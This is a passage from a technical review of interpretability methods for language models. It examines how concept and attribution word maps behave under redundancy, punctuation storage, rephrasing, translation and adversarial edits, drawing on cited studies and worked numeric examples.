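Occlusion can give both words in "dull and tedious" a score of zero, because removing either one leaves the other to express the concept, even though each would get full credit on its own. Suppose the concept score is the larger of two cues, each equal to 1 when its word is present. Occlusion then gives "dull" a score of 1 in "The plot was dull" and 0 in "The plot was dull and tedious".

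The zeros arise because the (invented) model takes the maximum and because occlusion removes one word at a time. KernelSHAP, which estimates an average over many combinations of removed words, would give about 0.5 to each. In half of the possible removal orders, "dull" is removed before the other and the score doesn't change. In the other half, it is removed after the other and the whole score is lost. Occlusion correctly shows that the sentence did not need "dull", while the average correctly shows that "dull" was one of two things that could have produced the concept.

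Deleting "dull" also raises the score of "tedious" from 0 to 1 without changing the concept score. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect for predictions in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. At each step, they removed the least important word from a question about which company won free advertising through a QuickBooks contest, while the model's answer stayed the same. "Advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. Removing a word barely changed the prediction but strongly changed how much the other words mattered, which Feng and colleagues call second-order sensitivity. They do not show that redundancy caused this shift, and a negation-like interaction could also have caused it.

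### Models that read from left to right

In a left-to-right model, a token's vector contains no information from later words, so a concept that depends on several words cannot appear before the last of them.

Suppose that "weak plot" scores 1 at a token once the model has read both "plot" and "dragged", and 0 before that. The concept first appears at "dragged" in "The plot dragged" and at "plot" in "It dragged, this plot", so an activation map marks different words in the two sentences, though they mean the same. Occlusion applied to the final vector gives "plot" and "dragged" a score of 1 each in both sentences, because removing either word drops the concept's score from 1 to 0. Left-to-right reading thus directly changes which words an activation map marks, but it affects an attribution map only where it changes the computation that leads to the final vector.

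*LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) points out that training optimises the last layer's vector at each position to predict the next token. Two long passages with quite different meanings can end in the same few words, so that "done" or "complete" is a likely next word in both. Their final vectors may then lie close together. This argument rests on how training works and on constructed examples. If it holds for a given model, a concept score taken from the final vector would depend heavily on the words that determine what comes next, which are often near the end.

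The position where the analyst reads the concept can matter a great deal. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) tested how well clusters of a small Llama model's vectors matched four sentiment labels, using a measure that is about 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The vector at the final position scored 0.129 when a prompt asked for the emotion and 0.056 with the text alone. The average of the vectors for the text's tokens, with the prompt included, scored only 0.010. All three scores are low, and clusters are a cruder tool than a concept vector. Still, a back-projection from the averaged vector would divide up a score that contains very little sentiment.

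### Sentiment at commas, full stops and names

Tigges and colleagues found that models gather information about sentiment at commas, full stops and certain nouns, even though these do not express sentiment themselves, and later use the information stored there.

Their main test used short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. Each story ends with one of their names followed by "feels very". The researchers measured how strongly Pythia-2.8b, a left-to-right model, favoured "excited" over "nervous" as the next word. They then replaced some of the vectors passed on by attention with those from a story in which the preferences were reversed, while freezing the attention weights so that the model could not shift its attention to other words.

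| Vectors replaced | Change in the preference between the two words |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase about parties, with its comma | −75% |
| The phrase, but not the comma | −38% |
| The comma alone | −37% |

The commas mattered about as much as the phrases before them. In a version with full stops, the full stops mattered more relative to the phrases as distance increased. Replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases when nothing separated the phrases from the rest of the story, 0.63 times with 10 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase, and 1.15 times with 22 tokens. The model also passed sentiment on to the repeated name near the end, and GPT-2 small collected it at the word "movie" in templated film reviews.

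Real film reviews gave a similar result. Tigges and colleagues erased the sentiment direction from Pythia-2.8b's vectors on reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Erasing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Erasing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the full effect. Erasing random directions had almost no effect. This shows that the model uses the sentiment stored at commas, but it doesn't show how much a single comma contributes in a particular review.

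An activation map may shade the comma after "John hates parties" because the model can store the concept there, while an attribution map should mostly credit "hates", the concept's source. Sentences put punctuation in different places, so restructuring a sentence can move the stored concept even if its source stays the same.

Later work suggests that such storage is common but that its form depends on the model. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. They set the vectors of full stops and question marks to zero at one layer, and in a separate run set all the other vectors to zero. These marks were both necessary and sufficient for good performance in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2, 1 of 24 in a DeepSeek model, and none in Gemma. The study tested reasoning questions,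 so it does not contradict the sentiment result, but it is a reason not to assume that any given model stores its summaries at punctuation.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured stored context more generally in *LLM-Microscope* by training a network to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's vectors. Punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns the worst, in every model they examined from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Deleting common function words from exam questions lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 43.0% to 36.5%, while deleting punctuation lowered it only to 41.9%. They take these losses as further evidence that models store context at such tokens, but the reconstruction test is more direct evidence, since removing "the" and "and" also makes a text harder to parse.

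Emotions behave in a similar way. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) prompted a model to respond to the same events in six emotional states and recorded the vector at the last input token. It reports that the vectors overlap at first and separate into clusters by emotion from layer 9 on. The last token was the same in all conditions, so it cannot be the source of that difference. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) trained classifiers to recover the emotion of a user's message from tokens in the model's reply. The signal faded over several hundred tokens, with anger and fear lasting the longest. Some of this signal may come from the reply itself, because a sympathetic reply to an angry message contains emotional wording of its own.

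BERT also stores some grammatical properties away from the obvious word. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) trained classifiers on averages of BERT's token vectors and divided the credit for each decision among the token positions. When the task was to predict whether a sentence's object was singular or plural, much of the credit went to "a", "an" and the word piece "-s". The tokenizer splits off "-s" only from words that are not in its vocabulary, so credit for the same property can fall on an ending in one sentence and on a whole noun in another. When the task was to predict sentence length, the full stop and the end-of-input marker mattered most in the higher layers.

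### Whose vector is it?

By the last layer, the hidden vector at a word's position may contain little information specific to that word, so printing the vector's score on top of the word could be misleading.

Brunner and colleagues tested this on BERT with 408 examples from a collection of paraphrases, and got two results that seem to conflict. A simple linear mapping followed by a search for the nearest match could still recover the input token from 93% of the last layer's vectors. Yet the word at a position contributed only a modest part of the vector there. They estimated contributions from gradients, with these results:

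| After layer | Median contribution of the position's own word | Vectors to which another word contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 (the last) | 10.7% | 30% |

Both results can be true, because a vector needs only a small, distinctive trace of a word to identify it. For activation maps, how much each word contributes to the vector matters more than whether the vector identifies its word. If the last-layer vector at "plot" scores highly on a concept, "plot" is probably the largest single contributor to that vector, but most of the vector's content comes from elsewhere. Nearby words contribute more than distant ones on average, so a misplaced score will often be close to its source.

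These measurements describe mixing in general, and the part of a vector that lies along one concept's direction may mix more or less than the whole vector. Because the model itself mixes information across positions, it is a mistake to interpret the score at a position as a score for the word there.

### Broken sentences

The result of occlusion depends on how the model handles a sentence with a gap in it, and that varies from sentence to sentence.

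Feng and colleagues showed how strange that handling can be when models make predictions on text. They repeatedly deleted the least important word as long as the model's answer stayed the same. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its original answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, questions in this reading test shrank to 2.3 words. People scored 32 on the F1 measure with the shortened questions and 81 with the originals, and they found the shortened questions hardly more sensible than questions with words removed at random.

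In another question, about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, "Broncos" was scored as the least important word. A person couldn't answer the question without it, but removing it hardly changed the model's confidence. Feng and colleagues blame the model, not the explanation, and they are right that the low score describes what this model does. The models in their tests predate BERT, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones, but ordinary training still does not teach a model to respond sensibly to fragments.

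Jourdan and colleagues make their word maps by applying occlusion to concept scores, so the maps have the same weakness. There is some evidence that such damage changes BERT's vectors. When Mohebbi and colleagues swapped two neighbouring words, "at" and "the", the credit for detecting the error moved to those two words, and across their test sentences the vectors of swapped words changed more than those of other words. They tested swaps rather than deletions, but a missing verb is at least as noticeable as two words in the wrong order. How much a deletion damages a sentence depends on the sentence's structure, so occlusion can introduce a difference between two paraphrases that the model would not show on intact text.

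### One direction for many ways of speaking

A map built on one concept vector covers only the part of the concept that lies along that vector. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how large that part is. They had GPT-4o write 3,536 texts about 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing its reservation times, with a good and a bad outcome for each event, in four tones and for four audiences. For each pair of positive and negative texts, they subtracted the negative text's internal vector from the positive text's.

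Averaged over many events, the differences for each tone and audience pointed in nearly the same direction in Llama, Mistral and Gemma (cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98, where 1 is identical). But for a single pair of texts, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Part of the remainder followed patterns for formal or casual texts that carried over to new events. Some of the remainder is probably not sentiment, because the two outcomes also differ in their facts.

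Suppose the sentiment vector is (1, 0), "confusing" in a casual complaint moves the sentence vector by (1, 0), and "inadequately" in a formal complaint moves it by (0.5, 0.9). The two moves are about equally long, but "confusing" scores 1 and "inadequately" scores 0.5. The formal word scores lower because the model represents the two complaints differently and the analyst chose to score both along a single direction.

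### Dividing by the total

The last step before printing a map, dividing each word's raw score by the sentence total, can also change the map. If a word with a raw score of 0.6 appears beside two words at 0.2 each, the total is 1.0 and the word's final score is 0.6. Beside seven words at 0.2 each, the total is 2.0 and its final score is 0.3. The concept word will therefore look fainter in a longer paraphrase of a short sentence, even though the model and the words' raw scores have not changed.

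Dividing by the largest score instead gives the word 1.0 in both sentences, but like any normalisation it hides how strongly each text expresses the concept. Raw scores avoid both problems, though they make the maps harder to compare by eye.

The percentages that Brunner and colleagues report are also shares of a total. Their texts average 58 tokens, so an even split would give each token about 1.7%. In the last layer, a word's own share is 10.7%, about six times that, so the loss of identity seems less severe than the 10.7% alone suggests.

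Longer texts dilute attention weights in a similar way, because those weights also add up to one. With equal attention, each word gets a third of the weight in a three-word text and an eighth in an eight-word text. This dilution is part of the model's computation and affects the concept score itself. Normalising the finished map then dilutes each word's value again.

### The film review again

The two versions of the film review contain one cue for a weak plot and no negation, so neither redundancy nor negation can make their maps differ. Both have eight words, so normalisation has little effect either. Other causes do separate them, at least in a left-to-right model and with one token per word:

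| Cause | "The acting was superb, but the plot dragged." | "Although the plot dragged, the acting was superb." | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading order | The vector at "dragged" can include "superb" | The vector at "dragged" cannot include "superb" | Model |
| Storage | The full stop is the first mark after "dragged" | The comma is the first mark after "dragged" | Model |
| Distance | "Dragged" is one token before the final full stop | "Dragged" is six tokens before it | Model |
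| Deleting "dragged" | The sentence ends in "but the plot" | It begins "Although the plot, the acting" | Procedure |

An activation map for "weak plot" could therefore peak on the full stop in one version and on the comma in the other, while an attribution map could still give most of the score to "plot" and "dragged" in both. BERT doesn't read left to right, so reading order has no effect there, but the word positions and the clauses still differ between the two versions.

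Negation and redundancy can also change which words get the score. "The plot never picked up" expresses the same concept through a negation, so "picked up" may get a negative score for its usual meaning or a positive one as part of the complaint. In "The plot dragged and the story crawled", "dragged" may score zero because "crawled" is enough to convey the concept. If "dragged" scores zero under occlusion but not under KernelSHAP, redundancy is a likely explanation, and removing both verbs together would test it. If a difference between the two versions of the review persists across several back-projection methods, it is more likely to come from the model than from the methods, although methods that all rely on deletion could share the same error.

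## Do the maps change when a sentence is rephrased?

Rewording a text does change the word maps for a model's predictions, but how much depends heavily on the attribution method. In one comparison of sentences with their translations, the average rank correlation between the two maps ranged from almost 0 to 0.72 across methods applied to the same models and sentences. For concept maps, there appears to be no published test that changes only a sentence's structure and then compares the word scores. The closest evidence is about the concept vector and the SAE features used to make a concept map.

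### Building the pairs

A sound test needs pairs of sentences that have the same meaning and differ in a single structural feature:

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | The critic praised the film. | The film was praised by the critic. |
| Clause order | Although the plot dragged, the acting was superb. | The acting was superb, although the plot dragged. |
| Negation scope | I don't think the plot works. | I think the plot doesn't work. |
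| Added clause | The plot dragged. | The plot dragged, as I told my sister on the way home. |

The two clause-order versions use the same eight words, so they make a cleaner comparison than the "but" and "although" versions of the film review. Active and passive sentences can't be compared as cleanly, because the English passive adds "was" and "by". Some of the difference between their maps may therefore come from length, and the added-clause pairs give a rough idea of how much.

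Human readers should check that a rephrased sentence keeps its meaning, because automatic similarity scores miss changes that matter. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) altered a news item about the Pittsburgh quarterback Ben Roethlisberger and a rival team's winning streak. "Ben vs. the streak" became "ben vs. the steelers", which sets him against his own team. The similarity score for the two texts was still 0.97 out of 1.

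The attribution target also has to stay the same. If the "weak plot" score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, there is less to divide among the words, so we would expect the map to change. For a prediction map, the model's confidence needs checking as well as the class. In another example from Ivankay and colleagues, the class stayed "Sci/Tech" while the confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.95.

Some pairs will fail these checks. Dropping them without comment would leave only the sentences the model handles consistently, which would make the maps look steadier than they are. The results should therefore include the number of failed pairs and, ideally, their maps.

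Next, the analyst matches the words by their role in the event, not by their position. "Critic" is the subject of the active sentence and follows "by" in the passive one, but it names the person who praises in both. "Was" and "by" have no counterpart in the active sentence. The analyst can put them in a separate group or count "was" as part of the verb, and this choice can determine the result.

### Comparing two maps

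The voice pair can serve as an example, with "approval" as the concept and these invented shares of the concept score:

| Word | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| critic | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| praised | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| film | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| other words | 0 | 0.10 |

Shared mass is the part of the total that both maps place on the same words. If a_j and b_j are the shares of word j in the two maps, then

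shared mass = Σ_j min(a_j, b_j) = 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.75

so a quarter of the score has moved. The measure needs scores that are not negative and add up to one. If a map has negative scores, the positive and negative parts need separate comparisons.

Rank correlation, also called Spearman correlation, looks only at the order of the words. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With n matched words and no ties,

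ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_j d_j² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_j is the difference between word j's ranks in the two maps. "Praised" drops from first to second, "film" rises from second to first, and "critic" stays third. That gives ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8) = 0.5.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring words that the two maps have in common. The top word is "praised" in one map and "film" in the other, so the top-1 overlap is 0. The top-2 overlap is 1, because "praised" and "film" are the top two words in both maps.

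Published tests also use Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores and not just their order, and cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of scores. The table gives all five measures for the invented maps. The last column assumes that the 0.10 for other words belongs entirely to "was" and counts it towards "praised".

| Measure | "Was" kept separate | "Was" counted with "praised" |
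|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Shared mass | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Rank correlation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |

A researcher could describe these maps as nearly identical or as differing on the most important word, depending on the measure. Changing how one auxiliary verb is treated moves the top-1 overlap from its lowest possible value to its highest. The researcher therefore needs to choose the measure and decide how to treat the auxiliary verb before looking at the maps.

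Rank correlation also depends on sentence length. Swapping the top two words lowers it from 1 to 0.5 in a map of three words, but only to 0.99 in a map of ten. In a long sentence, many words, such as articles and prepositions, have scores close to zero. Their order is mostly noise, yet it counts as much as the order of the words a reader would look at. Shared mass avoids this problem because near-zero scores contribute almost nothing to it.

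### How much would have changed anyway?

Part of the noise floor for concept maps comes from the concept vector, which varies with the random reference texts the analyst uses. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the variance of the learned vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random reference examples.

They proved this for large N under some technical assumptions, then tested it on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text. The text experiments used film reviews, a BERT sentiment classifier and SmolLM2, a small generative model. For BERT, the concepts came from hand-picked sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. For each value of N between 10 and 300, they learned 50 vectors from different random samples, summed the variances of their entries, and repeated this ten times. The 1/N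 pattern held approximately in all four kinds of data.

Wenkmann and Garreau did not compute word maps, but their result carries over to a simple kind. Suppose z is the sentence's internal vector and z₋ⱼ the vector after removing word j. With a dot product as the concept score, the occlusion score is

φ_j = z · v − z₋ⱼ · v = (z − z₋ⱼ) · v

Only v changes when the analyst relearns the concept, so the variance of the word's score is approximately

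(z − z₋ⱼ)ᵀ Σ (z − z₋ⱼ) / N

where the matrix Σ describes how the entries of v vary together. Four times as many reference texts therefore halve the typical error. If relearning the vector with 50 reference texts shifts a word's share by 15 points, as in the earlier example with "dragged", 450 texts should bring the shift down to about 5.

Measures based on order may not improve as reliably. Wenkmann and Garreau found a similar problem with Kim and colleagues' class-level score, which counts the inputs for which a concept pushes the prediction towards the class. The score often kept varying even as the vector stabilised, because effects near zero kept changing sign. Similarly, words with nearly equal scores can keep swapping ranks, which affects rank correlation and top-k overlap but hardly affects shared mass.

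To get stable vectors, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using as many reference texts as is practical and computing the vector as a difference of means, the average internal vector of the concept examples minus that of the random ones. In their comparison on tabular data, this gave the least variation for a given amount of computing. But they kept the concept examples fixed, and they cite earlier work in which different example sets for the same concept led to quite different vectors, so the full noise floor could be higher than their procedure suggests.

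If maps of the same active sentence from two independently learned vectors have a shared mass of 0.90, then 0.10 of the score moves without any rewording. If the active and passive maps also come from separate vectors and share 0.75, they differ by 0.25. Subtracting the 0.10 floor leaves about 0.15 for sentence structure. This is only an approximation, since the two kinds of change can overlap or cancel.

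A better design uses one vector for both sentences, so its errors affect both maps and partly cancel. Subtracting the full floor would then remove too much. Instead, the analyst can repeat the comparison with 50 refitted vectors and see whether "praised" loses a similar share each time. If the back-projection method masks words at random, the analyst also needs to repeat the runs with new seeds.

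### A random concept as a control

A change well above the noise floor may still have nothing to do with the concept. Removing "by" could disturb the passive sentence so badly that its score changes along almost any direction in representation space. To check this, the analyst can make the same two maps for random vectors of the same length as the concept vector, or for vectors learned from two random groups of texts. If those maps also have a shared mass of only 0.75, the change reflects how the model or the method handles passives in general. The control is also useful when the maps barely change, because a shared mass of 0.95 isn't specific to the concept if random vectors reach it too.

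Comparison with random vectors is a standard check on whether a concept affects a prediction, and *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes it for images. The paper also shows that an image concept's vector can depend on the layer and on where in the picture the concept appears. Similarly, in text, a "weak plot" vector learned from sentences that all end with the complaint might partly represent "complaint at the end", and its score would then drop when the clauses change places. The concept examples should therefore include both of the sentence structures that the test compares.

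### Active and passive sentences

The most direct published test of whether sentence structure changes the map looks at next-word predictions. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) paired sentences with active or passive rephrasings, aligned the tokens, and computed the rank correlation between the two maps. They used Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, and short stories from a collection of "why" questions.

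HETA combines three quantities for each token i:

score_i = M_i × (0.5 S_i + 0.5 I_i)

M_i is the token's share of the attention flow that reaches the prediction position. S_i comes from second derivatives, which can reveal influence that first derivatives miss when the model's output is locally flat. I_i measures how much the next-word probabilities change when the token is masked, much as occlusion does. None of the three can be negative.

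The full method reached a rank correlation of 0.91, well above that of its reduced versions. The table's last column shows how much the token scores varied when the researchers added small random noise to the token vectors.

| Version | Active/passive rank correlation | Variation under small noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.91 | 0.025 |
| Attention flow only | 0.72 | 0.031 |
| Masking only | 0.70 | 0.022 |
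| Second derivatives and masking, without attention flow | 0.68 | 0.049 |
| Second derivatives only | 0.54 | 0.087 |

Masking alone varied the least under noise but reached only 0.70 when the voice changed. A method's scores can therefore be very stable under tiny numerical changes and still shift when the grammar changes, so a noise test can't replace a test of structure.

The 0.91 is harder to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues do not report how many pairs they used or whether the model's prediction stayed the same within a pair. In next-word attribution, switching between active and passive voice can change the target word. "The critic praised the" leads to "film", while "The film was praised by the" leads to "critic", and there is little reason to expect maps for two different words to match. The target could have stayed the same if the rephrased sentence came early in a story. But most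 of the story's tokens would then have been identical in both versions, which would tend to raise the correlation.

Pramanik and colleagues also report that HETA beat the competing methods on this test. Its equal weighting of second derivatives and masking gave the highest correlation of the five weightings they compared. If they chose the weights partly for that reason, 0.91 is slightly higher than we should expect for new texts. But the gaps between versions are large compared with the variation across their three runs, which was below 0.04. This supports the conclusion that results depend heavily on the attribution method, even for the same model and kind of rephrasing.

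### The same sentence in another language

A translation changes nearly every word and often the word order too. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) trained two multilingual models on English examples, with three random seeds each, to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They then compared the maps for the models' predictions on English texts with those for Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations.

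An alignment program matched the words. Where several foreign words corresponded to one English word, Zaman and Belinkov added up the foreign words' scores. For example, the German "20 Uhr" matches "8pm", so they compared the score for "8pm" with the sum of the scores for "20" and "Uhr". They then computed the rank correlation for each pair of texts and averaged the results.

They explained two targets, the score of the model's predicted class and the loss, which measures the model's error relative to the correct label. For methods that score every entry of a word's vector, they also tried two ways of combining those scores. The mean keeps the sign, so scores of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel to zero. The L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares, discards the sign and gives 0.71 for the same two scores.

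| Method | Keeps the sign? | Top class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient, L2 | No | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Layer activation, L2 | No | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 | No | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Shapley sampling | Yes | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | Yes | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Occlusion | Yes | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Input × gradient, mean | Yes | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| LIME | Yes | 0.04 | 0.07 |

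Zaman and Belinkov point out that gradient-based methods usually did better than methods that remove words. The table shows a sharper division between maps with and without a sign. Integrated Gradients was tested both ways, and its correlation for the top class falls from 0.61 without the sign to 0.19 with it. A translation therefore seems to preserve how strongly a word affects the prediction much better than whether the word counts for or against the class.

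This matters for concept maps because Jourdan et al. and Le Bail et al. both keep the sign. Nobody seems to have checked whether the result holds for concepts, but if it does, their maps would be in the less stable group. HETA's scores have no sign, so its 0.91 is best compared with the upper part of the table, although the task and the kind of rewording differ.

The layer activation result shows why a random control is necessary. This method measures how strongly a layer responds at each word and ignores the attribution target, so its figures for the two targets are identical. It still reached 0.70, almost the best result in the table. A high correlation across translations can therefore come from properties of the words that have little to do with the prediction, such as how large their vectors tend to be. Zaman and Belinkov treat agreement as a sign of faithfulness, but this comparison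 cannot distinguish a map that explains the prediction from one that highlights the same prominent words whatever the target.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the models. When Zaman and Belinkov added Thai, Swahili and Urdu, the languages on which the models did worst, agreement between maps rose with the models' accuracy in each language (a correlation of 0.83). The choice of target may also contribute. If a model assigns different classes to the English text and its translation, the two top-class maps explain different classes. The loss depends on the correct label, which is the same in both languages, and this may be why the signed methods did slightly better with the loss as the target.

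### Searching for the worst rewording

Earlier tests on text searched for small edits that would change a map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) tested Integrated Gradients this way on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, using 872 sentences from film reviews. A program tried one kind of edit at a time, such as replacing words with synonyms, and usually changed no more than about 30% of a sentence. An attempt succeeded if the class stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the old and new maps fell below a threshold.

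| Edit | Average number of words changed | Sentences with a successful edit |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67% |
| Different form of the same word | 2.0 | about 39% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32% |

The 67% is the share of sentences for which a deliberate search found at least one set of synonyms that upset the map, not the share of synonyms that do so. The search also made a large difference for deletions. Deleting only the least important word succeeded for 7% of the sentences, but the search raised that to 32%. The misspellings were aimed at the word with the highest score, so "astounding" became "astoumding". A model may split such a word into unfamiliar pieces, and much of its score then has to go elsewhere.

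The threshold has the opposite effect, because the percentages count only drastic changes and leave out smaller ones that a reader might notice. Atmakuri and colleagues mention a cosine similarity of 0.6 for misspellings. By that standard, the invented active and passive maps, whose cosine similarity is 0.92, would count as unchanged even though their top words differ.

Few of these edits change a sentence's structure, but one pair from Atmakuri and colleagues comes close. The classifier judged both "I am happy" and "I am not unhappy" to be positive. Integrated Gradients gave "happy" a very high score in the first sentence but gave "not" a very low score in the second. Atmakuri and colleagues consider the low score a failure, since the second sentence is positive only because of "not". One example can't establish how often this happens, but it illustrates how a negated paraphrase can leave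 a map without an obvious cue word.

Ivankay and colleagues argued that a large change in the map means more if the change in the text is small. They defined a number k for each text s as the largest possible value of

(distance between the two maps) / (distance between the two texts)

over small edits that leave the predicted class unchanged. The distance between maps is (1 − r)/2, where r is their Pearson correlation, so it runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for opposite ones. One way to measure the distance between texts uses the similarity of their sentence vectors. A high k means that a hardly noticeable edit can change the map a great deal.

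Ivankay and colleagues show the effect with the example "press the delete key". Replacing "press" with "hit" lowered the correlation between the maps to −0.05, while the similarity of the sentences stayed at 0.98, which gave a k of 30. An older search method replaced "press" with "newspaper", which produced nonsense with a similarity of 0.8, a correlation of 0.6 and a k of only 1.1. Neither edit changed the predicted class. To find the better replacements, the researchers had a language model suggest words that fit the context and kept those that changed the map the most.

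Dividing by the distance makes sense for comparing edits of different sizes, but it is less suitable for careful paraphrases. If the similarity of an active and a passive sentence is 0.99 instead of 0.98, k doubles even though the difference between their maps stays the same. For pairs that people have already judged to be equivalent, the difference between the maps is easier to interpret on its own.

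All of these results concern predictions, and the search methods show the worst case. They are therefore weak evidence about how the map changes when someone reorders a sentence's clauses without trying to alter the map.

### What happens to the concepts

For concepts, the closest published result concerns which SAE features a text activates. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) examined features of two Gemma models and one Llama model. They appended the words "The previous sentence is about" to each text and took the features from the last token's vector. Then they had another language model write 50 variants of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym.

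| Model and number of SAE features | Top features shared after one synonym |
|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma2-2B, 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma2-9B, 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma2-9B, 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama3-8B, 131,000 | 66.2% |

Swapping one word for a synonym replaced around 30% of the most active features. The texts were short, mostly 5 to 30 tokens, so one word made up a noticeable part of each. Some synonyms probably also changed the meaning slightly, in which case a few of the new features would be correct.

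Li and colleagues separately tracked five of the most active features for each text, and no synonym switched any of them off. The turnover therefore seems to happen mainly among the weaker features. After a small rewording, an analyst will probably still be able to map a text's strongest feature, but a weaker one may no longer be active. Replacements chosen to do as much damage as possible changed far more features, although linear classifiers could still detect the general topic from the model's own vectors almost as often as before.

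This last finding is some evidence that a concept vector learned from labelled examples is steadier than an individual SAE feature. But a classifier only has to place a text on the correct side of a boundary, which it can do even if the concept score drops by half. Li and colleagues also did not trace any feature back to the words, so their test would not detect a case where a feature's activation stays the same while the credit for it moves from "praised" to "film".

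No published experiment appears to have taken one concept vector and one back-projection method, changed only the structure of a sentence, and compared the resulting word maps against a noise floor and random vectors. The work on predictions makes some instability likely, especially for maps that keep the sign, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for a concept.

The experiment needs too little computation for that to explain the gap. With 100 pairs for each of the four structural features and ten tokens per sentence, occlusion needs 11 encoder runs for each of 800 sentences, or 8,800 runs. The 50 refitted vectors and the random ones add almost no computation for these sentences, because the internal vectors stay the same and only the dot products need recomputing. Most of the work would be writing the pairs and having people check that the two sentences in each pair mean the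 same thing.

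## How much do maps of one concept differ across ordinary texts?

Across ordinary texts, the clearest signs of a concept fall on a small share of the words in the passages that people mark as expressing it. Shared mass and rank correlation cannot measure how this varies from text to text, because two texts about a weak plot may have no words in common. Researchers can instead compare each map with the marked passages and check how much those passages stand out from texts without the concept. Goldberg and colleagues did this for 26 concepts in text and many more in images, though their results are about concepts rather than predictions.

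### Texts and labels

| Source | Texts | Concepts | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 8,868 essays by US school students | Counterclaim, rebuttal | A passage of the essay |
| El Capitan | 2,232 customer reviews of an Apple operating system | Nine topics, such as "download" and "speed" | Whole sentences |
| GoEmotions | 5,427 Reddit comments | 14 emotions, such as joy and anger | The original comment |
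| iSarcasm | 1,734 tweets | Sarcasm | The original tweet |

The last two sources originally had one label for each short text, so there was no specific passage to locate. Goldberg and colleagues had GPT-4o write neutral sentences around the comments and tweets, so that the emotional or sarcastic part was only one passage in a longer text. That passage probably contrasts more sharply with its surroundings than it would in a typical post.

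The experiments used two language models: Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which also handles images, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which turns texts into vectors. Concept vectors were obtained in five ways: by averaging positive examples, training linear classifiers, clustering token vectors, training classifiers for those clusters, and using SAE features. Most of the detailed results are for Llama with linear classifiers.

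A label covers every token in its passage. For example, GoEmotions labels the comment "I didn't know that, thank you for teaching me something today!" as gratitude, so "today" counts as a gratitude token just as much as "thank" does. If "today" gets a low score, the concept vector may be working correctly, so some of the mismatch between maps and labels comes from the labels.

### How many tokens stand out

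For each concept, Goldberg and colleagues compared the scores of the labelled tokens with those of tokens from texts that lack the concept. They left out the unlabelled tokens in texts that contain the concept, because attention might have carried it to them.

The cutoff was the score that only 2% of the tokens without the concept exceed. If a concept vector did not separate the two groups, about 2% of the labelled tokens would exceed it too. On OpenSurfaces, a collection of photographs with labels for materials such as wood and glass, the share of labelled image patches above the cutoff rose with depth and peaked at about 40% on average. Even at the best depth, about 60% of the labelled patches did not exceed the cutoff.

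That figure comes from images. In the text collections, the share was generally lower and grew less from layer to layer. Many of the texts with a concept still contained at least one token above the cutoff, but this is limited evidence because texts without the concept can contain one by chance. If 2% of ordinary tokens exceed the cutoff and tokens vary independently, a 50-token text without the concept has a 64% chance of containing at least one.

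Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens with extremely high scores SuperActivators, and set a separate threshold for each concept. Most texts that contain a concept have at most about one SuperActivator for every five labelled tokens. After adjusting for text length, SuperActivators are not clearly more common at the beginning or end of a text. An analyst therefore can't use position alone to predict where a map will peak.

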